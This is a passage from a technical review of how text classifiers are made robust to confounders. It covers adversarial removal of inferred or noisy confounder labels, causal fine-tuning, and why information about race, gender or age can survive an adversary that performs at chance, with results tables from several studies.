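An adversary learns by comparing its predictions with recorded values of Z, so it can't train on texts that lack them. The developer has to infer Z first, and the adversary then removes whatever was inferred, which may not be the confounder. Results on text are mixed. The approach has a sound basis only when the developer knows something about the confounder that can't be inferred from the texts and labels.

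### Treating topic as the confounder

Kumar and colleagues made the most detailed attempt, in their work on identifying a writer's native language. They started with English Reddit posts by speakers of ten languages. The training posts, about 260,000 of them, all came from forums about Europe. Ordinary training gave 52.5% accuracy on new posts from those forums but only 25.7% on posts from other forums, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy fell because people in forums about Europe write about their own countries. The words most typical of Swedish speakers, for example, included "sweden", "stockholm" and "malmo".

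Nobody had recorded the topic of each post, so Kumar and colleagues computed a substitute from word statistics:

1. For each word w and language y, they calculated a log-odds score lo(w,y), which is high if speakers of y use the word much more than other writers do.
2. They squeezed each score into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function and rescaled the results to sum to 1 over the vocabulary. This gives a probability p(w|y) for each word.
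3. For each text, they multiplied the probabilities of all its words under each language and rescaled the products to sum to 1.

The result is a list of ten numbers, one per language. A post about Stockholm and Malmö would have most of its weight on Swedish, whoever wrote it. This list is Z, which the adversary is trained to predict from h.

In each round of the alternating training, a new, randomly initialised adversary learns to predict the topic list and joins a pool. The encoder then trains to make the output of one randomly chosen adversary from the pool uniform at each step.

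Kumar and colleagues used a pool of adversaries because a single adversary had failed. When they retrained one adversary in every round, its output became uniform by the end of each round, but in the next round it learned to predict the topics accurately again. The encoder had only changed how it encoded the topics, and the words that mattered most to the classifier were the same as before. With a pool, an encoding is still penalised if the newest adversary cannot predict the topics from it but an older one can.

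### Does the classifier generalise better?

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on the Reddit posts and on essays by people applying to study in the United States. The essays came from speakers of eleven languages and answered eight prompts. For the out-of-domain test, the researchers left the essays on one prompt out of training, tested on those essays, and averaged the results over all eight prompts. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

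| Method | Essays, familiar prompts | Essays, new prompt | Reddit, Europe forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.0 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 25.7 |
| Pool of adversaries, log-odds topics | 61.9 | 60.4 | 48.8 | 22.9 |
| Pool of adversaries, LDA topics | 59.1 | 50.1 | 46.2 | 21.9 |
| Gradient reversal, log-odds topics | 12.7 | 13.6 | 22.5 | 15.7 |
| Linear classifier, style features only | 55.3 | 50.9 | 21.2 | 18.5 |

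The third row shows that the choice of Z mattered a great deal. The training procedure is the same, but Z is 50 topics from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard method that finds topics without using the labels, by grouping words that occur together. Accuracy on new prompts was 10 points lower than with the log-odds topics and 8 points lower than with no adversary.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that their model generalises better than a standard classifier, but their results support this only on the essays, where it was 2.1 points better with almost no loss on familiar prompts. On Reddit, they compared their method only with other ways of suppressing topic. It beat all of them, but ordinary training was 3.7 points better on the Europe forums and 2.8 points better elsewhere. Each test set had about 32,000 posts, so sampling error cannot explain these differences.

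Their better evidence on Reddit comes from masking. They replaced the 20 highest-scoring topical words in the test posts with a placeholder and ran the trained classifiers again:

| Classifier | Europe forums, intact | Europe forums, masked | Other forums, intact | Other forums, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.5 | 32.8 | 25.7 | 21.0 |
| Pool of adversaries | 48.8 | 38.7 | 22.9 | 21.6 |

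On the Europe forums, masking lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 19.7 points and the adversarial one's by 10.1, so the adversaries removed only about half of the dependence on these words. Kumar and colleagues also tried a much simpler remedy, masking the same words in the training data too and using no adversary. This matched the adversarial classifier's 38.7% accuracy on the masked posts, and accuracy on the other forums was 21.9%.

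The masking results also help to explain why the adversaries lowered accuracy on the other forums. The ordinary classifier lost 4.7 points there when the words were hidden, so the words had been helping it. A Swede is presumably more likely than a Greek to mention Sweden in any forum. The link between topic and language was weaker outside the Europe forums but had not reversed.

A proper test of the method would use posts by people writing about countries other than their own. Kumar and colleagues give one example, a post about Polish history by a Swedish speaker. The ordinary classifier labelled it Polish, probably because of the word "poland". The adversarial classifier got it right, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that it used errors such as "we would been". They did not build a test set of such posts, so nobody knows how the method would do under a real reversal.

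They also examined which words the classifiers used. Attention weights measure how much each word contributes to the representation. By this measure, the ordinary classifier relied most on country names and the adversarial one on words like "the", "in" and "of". That fits the aim, since learners of English find articles and prepositions hard. But "greece", "romania", "france", "finland", "french" and "finnish" were still among the adversarial classifier's top 18 words by a second measure, based on how strongly the prediction responds to each word.

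### When the inferred confounder contains the evidence

The log-odds topics are defined circularly. Kumar and colleagues compute Z by multiplying word probabilities for each label and comparing the products, which is how naive Bayes, a simple text classifier, predicts a label. Z is therefore a rough prediction of the writer's native language. The encoder has to help one network predict the native language while preventing another from reproducing Z.

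This does little harm if the high-scoring words are all irrelevant to the task, as most of them were on Reddit. But the list for German speakers included "also". German has a word with the same spelling that means "so", and German speakers may well overuse the English one, which would be stylistic evidence that the classifier is supposed to use.

The smoking example shows how badly the method could go wrong elsewhere. In the training data, 350 of the 500 smokers and 150 of the 500 non-smokers mention cigarettes. Suppose that all the women and none of the men use the word "makeup", so that 400 smokers and 100 non-smokers use it. The log-odds ratios are:

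- "cigarettes": ln[(350/150) / (150/350)] ≈ 1.7
- "makeup": ln[(400/100) / (100/400)] ≈ 2.8

Both words would get high scores, and an adversary trained on the resulting topics would push the encoder to drop both. "Makeup" scores higher only because it is the better predictor in this sample. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers mentioned cigarettes, the order would be reversed. This is less of a problem in native-language identification, because Kumar and colleagues knew in advance that they wanted style and not subject matter, and could check the word lists against that knowledge. Landeiro and Culotta (2018) likewise stress controlling only for real confounders.

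No cleverer statistic can remove the need for such knowledge. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that texts and labels alone do not determine which features are genuine, even if the data come from several environments in which the misleading feature behaves differently. Their example has two yes-or-no features, the shape and the colour of a handwritten digit. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time, and two different processes can produce these data:

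- Shape determines the label, with 25% noise. Colour is a misleading cue that agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- Colour determines the label, with 15% noise. Shape is the misleading cue, and agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

If the two environments are equally large and nobody records which example came from which, the pooled data are the same in both situations. Both features are right in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of cases, and the frequencies of the other three combinations of right and wrong also match. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data must therefore treat the two situations alike, so it will be wrong in one of them.

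Lin and colleagues also ran the experiment, using test data in which the misleading feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. One method they tried, from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), uses an ordinary classifier to split the training data into groups, then looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every group. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

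| Method | Shape is genuine | Colour is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Inferred groups | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation with recorded environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

The inferred groups worked only when the ordinary classifier relied on the wrong feature. In the smoking example, the smokers that the gender detector classifies correctly are all women, and the smokers it misclassifies are all men. Knowing each person's smoking label and whether the detector was right therefore reveals their gender, even though nobody recorded it. But if cigarettes were the stronger cue, the ordinary classifier would rely on them, and the same procedure would select cigarettes as the cue to suppress.

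*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* proves that its split is the best possible when the ordinary classifier uses only the misleading feature. The guarantee does not extend to classifiers that use both misleading and genuine features, as most text classifiers do. The method still helped on one image dataset where the features were mixed.

Lin and colleagues' own solution uses extra information that comes with the data, such as the date or location of each example. Their method learns to divide the examples into groups from this information alone, looking for the division that makes misleading features most unstable. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for it to find the genuine features. Many text collections come with dates, forum names or author accounts, which are much easier to get than labels for the confounder.

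### Finding confounders from other records

Two studies of text have inferred the confounder from something other than its link with the label. In *Discovering and Controlling for Latent Confounds in Text Classification*, Landeiro, Tran and Culotta (2019) use a neural topic model to find topics that differ between the training and test data. They treat these topics as potential confounders and train a classifier adversarially to be invariant to them. They report that this outperforms a state-of-the-art domain adaptation method and is competitive with methods that are given the confounders in advance.

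This avoids some of the circularity, because a topic is treated as a possible confounder if it changes, rather than if it predicts the label. It also gives the adversary information about the coming shift, which training on a recorded Z doesn't. However, the developer needs texts from the population where the classifier will be used.

However, confounding can shift without any change in how common each topic is. In the smoking example, half the users are women and half mention cigarettes, both in training and in use, so comparing topic frequencies would not reveal the shift. The texts differ only in which words occur together, since 62% of the women mention cigarettes in training and 38% do in use. A topic can also become more common without any change in its link to the label, and it may be genuine evidence. For example, cigarettes would become a more common topic if more people in the new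 population smoked.

Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, used records of who each text was addressed to. They trained a classifier to predict whether a Facebook comment was addressed to a man or a woman. They reasoned that a comment is likely to contain bias if it reveals the addressee's gender without any obvious clue. The comments were addressed to 412 members of the US Congress and 105 other public figures.

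Field and Tsvetkov had to deal with two kinds of confounder. The first was the post that the comment replied to, since male and female politicians write about different things. They could observe the posts, so they used propensity matching. They estimated the probability that a woman had written each post, paired posts by women with posts by men that had a similar probability, and discarded the rest. The second was the addressee's other traits, such as nationality or occupation. The data contained 184,000 comments to nine female tennis players and 29,000 to one male player, so the word "tennis" predicted a female addressee. Matching cannot remove this second kind of confounder, because not every female senator, for example, has a male equivalent.

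For these other traits, they used Kumar and colleagues' adversarial method, but calculated the log-odds scores for each person addressed instead of each label. A comment that mentions tennis, for example, gets high weights for tennis players. The adversary tries to predict these weights, and the encoder learns to make the adversary's output uniform over everyone in the training data.

This is less circular than scoring words by the label, but the conflict remains, because knowing the person means knowing the person's gender. Training aims for an h from which even the best adversary could only assign every person equal probability. The total probability assigned to women would then be the same for every comment, so h could not contain any information about gender. The method can therefore work only if training does not fully reach this goal. Giving the adversary the gender label as well would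 avoid the problem, because the encoder would then only have to hide which woman or which man the comment addressed.

Field and Tsvetkov tested the classifier on comments to people who were not in the training data:

| Training | Public figures, accuracy | Public figures, F1 | Politicians, accuracy | Politicians, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 23.2 |
| Adversary | 65.1 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 17.4 |
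| Matching | 56.0 | 65.4 | 46.7 | 28.5 |
| Matching and adversary | 59.7 | 68.2 | 51.4 | 28.8 |

The adversary raised accuracy in all four comparisons and F1 in three. The paper presents this as evidence that the classifier had learned how people address women in general, not just particular women. The evidence is weak, because a change in how often the classifier answers "woman" could produce several of these gains, as well as the combination of higher accuracy and lower F1 for politicians. In the public-figures test set, 64.1% of the comments were to women, so always answering "woman" would give an accuracy of 64.1% and an F1 of 78.1. Among the politicians, always answering "man" would be right 82% of the time, more often than any of the four classifiers.

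They also tested the classifiers on a task they hadn't trained them for, picking out reports of gender-related slights from a collection of 1,604 reported slights of various kinds. Here the adversary raised F1 in all four comparisons but accuracy in only two. Names of US states were still among the words that most influenced the predictions on the training data, and Field and Tsvetkov say that more work is needed to eliminate the confounders entirely. They were trying to find biased comments, not to maximise accuracy, so these results don't refute their method, but they don't show that adversarial removal of an inferred confounder makes a classifier robust either.

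### Predicting the confounder with another classifier

Often the developer knows what the confounder is but lacks labels for it. If somebody has recorded gender for other authors, for example, a classifier trained on their texts can guess the gender of each author in the developer's training data. The guesses will contain errors, and Landeiro and Culotta (2017) studied the effects of these errors in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*.

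Errors in the confounder labels make the confounding look weaker than it is. Suppose a random 20% of the genders in the smoking data are wrong. Of the 500 people recorded as women, 400 are women, of whom 80% smoke, and 100 are men, of whom 20% smoke. The recorded smoking rate for women is therefore 68% instead of 80%, and for men it is 32% instead of 20%. The correlation between gender and smoking appears to be 0.36 when it is really 0.6.

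Landeiro and Culotta corrected for confounding with backdoor adjustment, which gives the classifier the confounder Z as an extra input in training and later averages its predictions over the possible values of Z. They predicted whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder, and measured robustness by how much F1 varied as the link between gender and city changed. The standard deviation of F1 rose from 0.028 with correct gender labels to 0.062 when 20% of the labels were wrong.

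They tried two remedies. The simpler one discards users whose predicted gender is uncertain. The other, correlation matching, first estimates the true correlation from the observed one:

r = r′ × √(1 + V_e/V_z)

Here r′ is the observed correlation, V_e is the variance of the errors in Z, and V_z is the variance of the predicted genders minus V_e. In the smoking example, V_e is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and V_z is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, so the formula gives 0.36 × 1.67 = 0.6, the correct value. An algorithm then changes some of the predicted genders to bring the correlation closer to this estimate, while keeping the genders as plausible as possible according to the gender classifier.

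The table shows the standard deviation of F1 for gender classifiers of different quality, so lower values are better.

| F1 of the gender classifier | No correction | Uncertain users discarded | Correlation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| 0.670 | 0.067 | 0.078 | 0.035 |
| 0.645 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| 0.557 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.124 |

With the best gender classifier, correlation matching raised F1 by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts and came close to the results with true genders. It made results worse when the gender classifier was not much better than guessing. Discarding users whose predicted gender was uncertain helped little, partly because only about half the users remained at a confidence threshold of 0.9. When Landeiro and Culotta predicted smoking instead of city, the results were less stable, and without any shift the most robust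 methods scored about 5 points lower than the others.

They did not test an adversary, but one can work out how random errors would affect it. If a fraction p of the values of Z are wrong, independently of everything else, the probability that a text with representation h is *recorded* as a woman's is

p + (1 − 2p) × P(woman|h)

The probability that the noisy label is "woman" given h is the same for every h only if P(woman|h) is too. An encoder that completely defeated an adversary trained on the noisy genders would therefore also have removed the true gender. The errors weaken the adversary's signal, by 40% when the error rate p is 0.2, but they do not change what the encoder must remove. The argument also holds within each class, so it applies to CDANN.

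A classifier's errors are systematic, however. A gender classifier tends to label a woman as a man if her writing lacks the features it associates with women. An adversary trained on its labels learns to recognise those same features, so the encoder can keep any other traces of gender.

The dialect labels in Xia and colleagues' work on abusive tweets have this weakness. An existing model estimated how strongly each tweet's words were associated with African American users, and Xia and colleagues labelled the tweet as African American English only if the probability was at least 80%. All other tweets, even those at 79%, went into the second group. The same model labelled the dialect of tweets in their test sets from the two abuse datasets, so those tests could not reveal errors against speakers whose dialect it had missed. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, calls recognising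 dialect from text "tricky and contended", and recommends labels from human annotators, or methods that don't need dialect labels, over a model's guesses.

Labelling a small sample by hand may be enough. *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) proposes adversarial training that needs Z for only a small number of texts. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) tested a spectral method, which removes an attribute from representations without an adversary, with labels for only 5,000 of the 100,000 texts in a sentiment task. The method removed slightly less of the attribute than it did with all the labels, but the representations were still much less biased than the originals, and accuracy on the main task hardly changed. For a confounder that people can recognise, labelling a few thousand texts looks safer than inferring Z for all of them.

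### Fine-tuning without a record of Z

A more recent method has no adversary and no estimate of Z. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, start from the idea that a pretrained model has not yet learned the misleading link in the developer's training data. What a text's representation has in common before and after fine-tuning should therefore be more trustworthy than what fine-tuning added. Their procedure has four parts:

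1. They keep a frozen copy of BERT and fine-tune another, so each text has two representations.
2. They train a layer to extract a vector C from either representation, with a penalty if the two versions of C differ. A further term stops C from becoming the same for every text.
3. They compute a second vector, Φ, from the fine-tuned model's word embeddings, which represent words before the network has taken context into account. Φ is meant to capture superficial cues.
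4. The classifier predicts the label from C and Φ together. But it pairs each text's C with the Φ of other texts, and averages the predictions over 20 such shuffles. A superficial cue in the text can then no longer sway the prediction through Φ.

Yu and colleagues inserted misleading cues into Amazon and Yelp reviews. The cues agreed with the sentiment label 90% of the time in training and between 90% and 10% of the time in testing. In two experiments, the cue was a pattern in common words such as "and" and "the". In the third, it was a string naming the website the review supposedly came from, which is close to confounding by provenance. The table shows F1 in per cent when the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time in testing.

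| Method | Common words, Amazon | Common words, Yelp | Website name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.3 | 49.2 | 37.8 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 56.4 | 58.4 | 49.2 |
| Weight averaging | 59.8 | 62.9 | 47.4 |

Causal fine-tuning gained 7 to 11 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lost less than one point when the cue kept its training strength. However, weight averaging did better in both experiments with common words. This general-purpose technique averages the network's weights from several stages of training and involves no theory of confounding. When Yu and colleagues made the cue in the Amazon reviews four times as strong, causal fine-tuning was ahead by 1.3 points after the reversal, but at eight times the strength the difference was less than 0.1 points. Even with causal fine-tuning, F1 on reviews with a reversed website name was about what guessing would give. Yu and colleagues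 did not compare causal fine-tuning with an adversary or any other method that uses a record of Z.

The impossibility result applies here too, so the method needs a source of information about the confounder, and it uses the pretrained model. When Yu and colleagues replaced the frozen representation with a second copy of the fine-tuned one, F1 after the reversal of the website name fell from 49.2 to 37.2, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. The method could also fail on a real confounder that the pretrained model already represents. If a hospital's writing style is equally recognisable before and after fine-tuning, the procedure will treat it as stable and store it in C.

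## Why can the confounder survive an adversary that performs at chance?

An adversary may fail to remove Z even when Z is recorded correctly for every training text. The failure is easy to miss because the adversary's accuracy can fall to chance, which looks like success. Elazar and Goldberg showed this with encoders trained adversarially on tweets. They froze the encoder and trained a probe to predict the author's race, gender or age from h. The probe did clearly better than chance, although it had the same architecture as the adversary and was trained on the same tweets.

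### Race, gender and age in tweets

One main task was to predict a tweet's sentiment, which Elazar and Goldberg inferred from its emojis before deleting them. The other was to predict whether the tweet had mentioned another user, after they had deleted the user names.

The race labels came from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users, in which an existing model had estimated race from location and vocabulary. The gender and age labels came from a collection of tweets by 436 people, and annotators had checked these people's profiles. Each experiment used about 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets, balanced so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows a classifier's accuracy in recovering each attribute, in per cent.

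| Main task and attribute | Encoder trained to predict the attribute | Probe, no adversary | Probe, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions, race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions, gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

In all four experiments, the adversary's final accuracy was within four percentage points of 50%. Training against it did make the probe less accurate than it was without an adversary. Leakage above chance fell by 59% for race in the sentiment task, but by only 16% for gender.

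Overall accuracy was only 56%, but the leakage was concentrated in certain tweets, for which race was still easy to recover. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten random seeds and trained a probe to predict race from each encoder. At least nine of the ten probes made the same prediction for 946 of the development tweets, almost a tenth of them, and these predictions were correct for 776, or 82%.

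They also found that the encoder had failed to remove the attributes even from its training tweets, so the problem was not just a failure to generalise to new ones. Probes trained on 90% of the training tweets recovered the attributes in the other 10% with accuracies of 58.1% to 64.3%. On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in adversarial training, the probe recovered race 59.7% of the time.

### When the attribute is linked to the label

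These datasets contained no confounding, because each attribute was equally common in both classes. Elazar and Goldberg also built a version of the sentiment task with confounding as strong as in the smoking example. In this version, 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group, and 80% of those with the other sentiment came from the other group. They still trained and tested the probe on balanced tweets, so it could not succeed just by recognising sentiment.

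| Adversaries | Sentiment accuracy (%) | Probe's accuracy above 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 23.5 |
| One, 300 hidden units | 76.8 | 10.6 |
| One, 500 hidden units | 74.8 | 13.8 |
| One, 1,000 to 8,000 hidden units | 70.5 to 73.9 | 18.4 to 19.4 |
| Two | 70.6 | 20.8 |
| Three | 73.6 | 17.9 |
| Five | 71.5 | 8.6 |

A single small adversary removed more than half of the leakage. Every larger adversary did worse, and changing λ didn't help. Five adversaries left the least leakage, but sentiment accuracy was five points lower than with one. Two adversaries left twice as much leakage as one, which is hard to explain when five left less. The table gives only one figure for each setting, and some of these differences may be random variation between runs, so the two-point advantage of five adversaries over one is weak evidence that five remove more leakage.

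The sentiment column suggests that the classifier was still using race. Without an adversary, the same network had scored only 67.4% on balanced tweets. The rise to 79.5% presumably came from the new link between race and sentiment, and the classifier kept most of that gain when it was trained with one adversary.

### Two ways to fool an adversary

A toy example shows how h can keep all its information about gender while the adversary fails. Let h be a single number, equal to *a* for women and −*a* for men. The adversary multiplies h by a weight *w* and predicts "woman" if the result is positive. With *a* = 1 and *w* = 1, it classifies everyone correctly.

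If the encoder then changes *a* to −1, the adversary misclassifies everyone and the encoder's penalty falls. But h separates women from men as well as before, and a newly trained probe would classify everyone correctly.

The adversary will respond by making *w* negative, and the encoder can then flip the sign back. If both use gradient reversal with very small steps and there is no label loss, the update rules imply that

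*a*² + λ*w*² = constant

The two weights therefore keep circling, and the information disappears only at the instant when *a* passes through zero. With larger steps the sum grows, so the circles get wider. Real networks have a label loss and many more weights, and they may settle down, but gradient reversal alone doesn't cause that. Kumar and colleagues saw this kind of re-encoding in their work on native language identification.

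The encoder could also flip the sign for only half of the texts, and use a second number to record which half. An adversary that used only the first number would then be right exactly half the time. The result is the second toy example, in which h consists of two numbers, each 1 or −1, and gender depends on their product:

| | Second number is 1 | Second number is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| First number is 1 | Woman | Man |
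| First number is −1 | Man | Woman |

If the four cases are equally common, each number averages zero among both women and men. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the averages are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess. The best linear adversary would therefore give every text a 50% probability of being by a woman. A network with two hidden units could instead compute the absolute value of the sum, which is 2 for women and 0 for men, and recover gender perfectly.

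This gap between linear and nonlinear classifiers can be large in practice. *TEMPER* (2026) tested LEACE, which equalises the groups' averages, on the vectors of a face recognition system. A nonlinear classifier then predicted gender with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 95.8% on the original vectors.

A lack of capacity cannot fully explain Elazar and Goldberg's results, because the adversary could represent any function that the probe could. The main difference was that the probe learned from a fixed encoder, while the adversary learned from one that was still being trained against it. Larger adversaries also failed to reduce the leakage of race in the sentiment task. Capacity may matter in some cases, though, because an adversary with 8,000 hidden units reduced the leakage of gender from 8.5 points to 5.4.

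Stacey and colleagues found that a bias classifier independent of the adversaries still reached 58% accuracy by the end of adversarial training, even though the representation was not frozen. This suggests that the encoder had adapted to its particular adversaries rather than simply changing too fast for any classifier to follow.

Elazar and Goldberg tried to help the adversary keep up with the encoder by training it before its gradient reached the encoder, resetting its weights at intervals, adding hidden layers and applying dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. None of these methods worked better than changing the adversary's size, its weight in the loss or the number of adversaries.

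### Rare words

Rare words may also retain information about the confounder, because training adjusts a word's embedding only when the word appears in a batch. Adversarial training therefore updates the embedding of "the" often, but rarely updates that of an unusual spelling found in one dialect.

Elazar and Goldberg compared the words in two groups of tweets. The ten probes had consistently predicted the author's race in the first group and were evenly split on the second. After removing the words that appeared in both groups, Elazar and Goldberg found that the words left in the first, such as "Bestfrand" and "Naw", were significantly rarer. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because distinctive spellings are rare and revealing even without adversarial training, and they didn't compare the results with those from an encoder trained without an adversary.

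Embeddings were also the smaller part of the problem. Elazar and Goldberg combined the embeddings of one encoder with the LSTM of another, using an encoder trained without an adversary and one trained against five:

| | Embeddings trained without an adversary | Embeddings trained against five |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained without an adversary | 64.5 | 67.8 |
| LSTM trained against five | 59.3 | 54.8 |

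The figures are the probe's accuracy on race. Replacing the LSTM changed this accuracy much more than replacing the embeddings. Oddly, replacing only the embeddings increased the leakage, which may be because the mixed encoders' parts had not been trained together. Even so, most of the information the probe used seems to have come from how the LSTM combined words.

### Does the leakage extend to new people?

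A probe can succeed without learning anything general about an attribute. The training tweets for gender and age came from at most 436 people, so each person wrote hundreds of them on average. If one of the men often tweeted about a particular football club, the probe could learn to associate the club with men. That would help it classify his other tweets but not anyone else's.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, repeated the gender and age experiments. They trained probes on the original collection, then tested them on texts by authors who were not in the training data and on texts from other collections. The table shows the probes' accuracy in per cent.

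| Test texts | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 67.9 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| 100 other Twitter users | – | – | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| Another Twitter dataset | – | – | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Blogs | 50.6 | 55.1 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 48.3 |

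The leakage vanished on most of the new collections. It also vanished for encoders trained without an adversary, where a probe that recovered age 67.9% of the time in the original collection performed close to chance on all the others. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on correlations specific to one sample, and that the leakage would not bias decisions about new people.

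The evidence for this is good but incomplete. Leakage remained above chance for new authors in the original collection, and for age in blogs. The result for the 100 other Twitter users is hard to interpret. An accuracy of 52.6% on 49,600 tweets would be about eleven standard errors above chance if the tweets were independent. Tweets by the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty is much larger.

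Barrett and colleagues also did not train new probes on the other collections. A probe trained on tweets might fail on blogs because the encoder represents age differently there, even if h still contains age. Their test is relevant to the label classifier, however, which also learns from one sample and must then work on others.

Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, where the original evidence was stronger. The probe had recovered race 59.7% of the time on unseen tweets, from a corpus with 2.8 million users, so memorising individuals is a less likely explanation. The race labels came partly from the words in the tweets, so the same features of dialect recur throughout the corpus. They say their results leave intact the main claim of the 2018 paper, that adversarial training does not always remove bias.

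When Z is the hospital a note came from, the natural test is on new patients at the same hospitals, because the classifier will be used there. The staff's habits and templates will probably still be recognisable in the new notes.

### Several adversaries at once

An encoder may adapt less easily to several adversaries than to one. In Elazar and Goldberg's balanced sentiment task, five adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn sentiment. Stacey and colleagues got their best results with twenty adversaries when the representation had 2,048 dimensions, but found that five were enough when it had 256.

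Adversaries that differ only in their random starting weights may all learn to detect the same features. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, therefore added a penalty for similarity:

λ_diff × Σ ‖H_iᵀH_j‖² over every pair of different adversaries i and j

H_i contains the hidden-layer outputs of adversary i for a batch of texts, and the double bars mean the sum of the product's squared entries. The penalty is zero when the adversaries' hidden features are orthogonal, so each adversary has to detect Z in a different way.

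Han and colleagues tested this on tweets. The label was sentiment, and Z was dialect, used as a stand-in for race. In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. The test data was balanced to remove this link between dialect and sentiment, so the experiment tests confounding shift as well as leakage. The figures are averages over ten runs, in per cent or percentage points.

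| Training | Accuracy | Gap in one class | Gap in the other class | Race recovered from h | Race recovered from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Three independent adversaries | 74.1 | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5 | 61.1 |

The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two dialects among tweets with the same sentiment. A single adversary produced most of the improvement, and three independent adversaries did no better. Making the adversaries diverse reduced both gaps by about four more points.

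Hardly any of this shows up in the leakage from h. Race was almost as easy to recover after adversarial training as before, even with a linear probe. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to their frozen pretrained encoder and recommend fine-tuning it against the adversary. That can't be the full explanation, because they measured h after two more layers that they did train against the adversary.

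### Information that the classifier does not use

The label classifier can ignore information that h contains. Suppose h has one number for mentions of cigarettes and another for gender, and the label classifier gives the second a weight of zero. A probe would recover gender perfectly, but changing the gender number would not change any prediction. As long as mentions of cigarettes are equally informative for women and men, a shift in the link between gender and smoking would do no harm.

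The two toy examples differ in whether the label classifier can use gender. If gender is the product of two numbers, a linear label classifier trained with cross-entropy can't benefit from it, and neither can a linear adversary. If the encoder has only flipped a sign, the label classifier can adjust its weight and keep using gender. So finding a probe that beats the adversary isn't enough to tell whether predictions are at risk.

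*Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared leakage with differences in accuracy across several methods. Its tweet data had the same skewed training set and balanced test set. It measured fairness as 100 minus the root mean square (a kind of average) of the gaps between dialects within each class.

| Method | Accuracy | Fairness | Race recovered from h |
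|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 61.2 | 87.9 |
| Diverse adversaries | 75.6 | 90.4 | 78.8 |
| Race given to the classifier, with balanced training | 76.2 | 90.1 | 100.0 |
| Contrastive training | 75.8 | 88.1 | 54.2 |

The third method gives the classifier race directly, so leakage is complete, but its predictions were about as fair as the adversarial method's. Contrastive training, which arranges representations so that texts with different values of Z mix together, nearly eliminated leakage, but its predictions were slightly less fair than those of either method.

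The pattern was clearer in a second task, predicting professions from online biographies with a frozen BERT and gender as Z. Contrastive training again had the least leakage (76.3%, compared with 98.0% for ordinary training), but its fairness score (84.3) was slightly below that of ordinary training (85.1). Training with the adversaries left more leakage than contrastive training (88.6%) but had a higher fairness score (90.6).

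Shen and colleagues also report correlations between low leakage and fairness of 0.07 for tweets and −0.22 for biographies. These figures add little because they come from simulated points based on five runs of each method. The individual comparisons already show that low leakage is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

Leakage still matters if somebody reuses h or retrains the label layer. For the current classifier, it is only a warning.

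### Larger pretrained models

The same problem occurs in transformers. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested several removal methods, including an adversarial one, on fine-tuned BERT. They trained various nonlinear probes to predict Z and reported the accuracy of the best probe. Even with the best method before Obliviator, that accuracy was still 12 to 14 points above chance on three tasks, two with race as Z and one with gender.

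Their own method reached chance on all three, with little loss of accuracy on the two tweet tasks. It minimises a statistical measure of dependence that includes nonlinear relationships, and uses no adversary. The information could therefore be removed from BERT. But removal reduced accuracy more as the link between label and attribute in the data became stronger, which is when a developer would want to remove a confounder.

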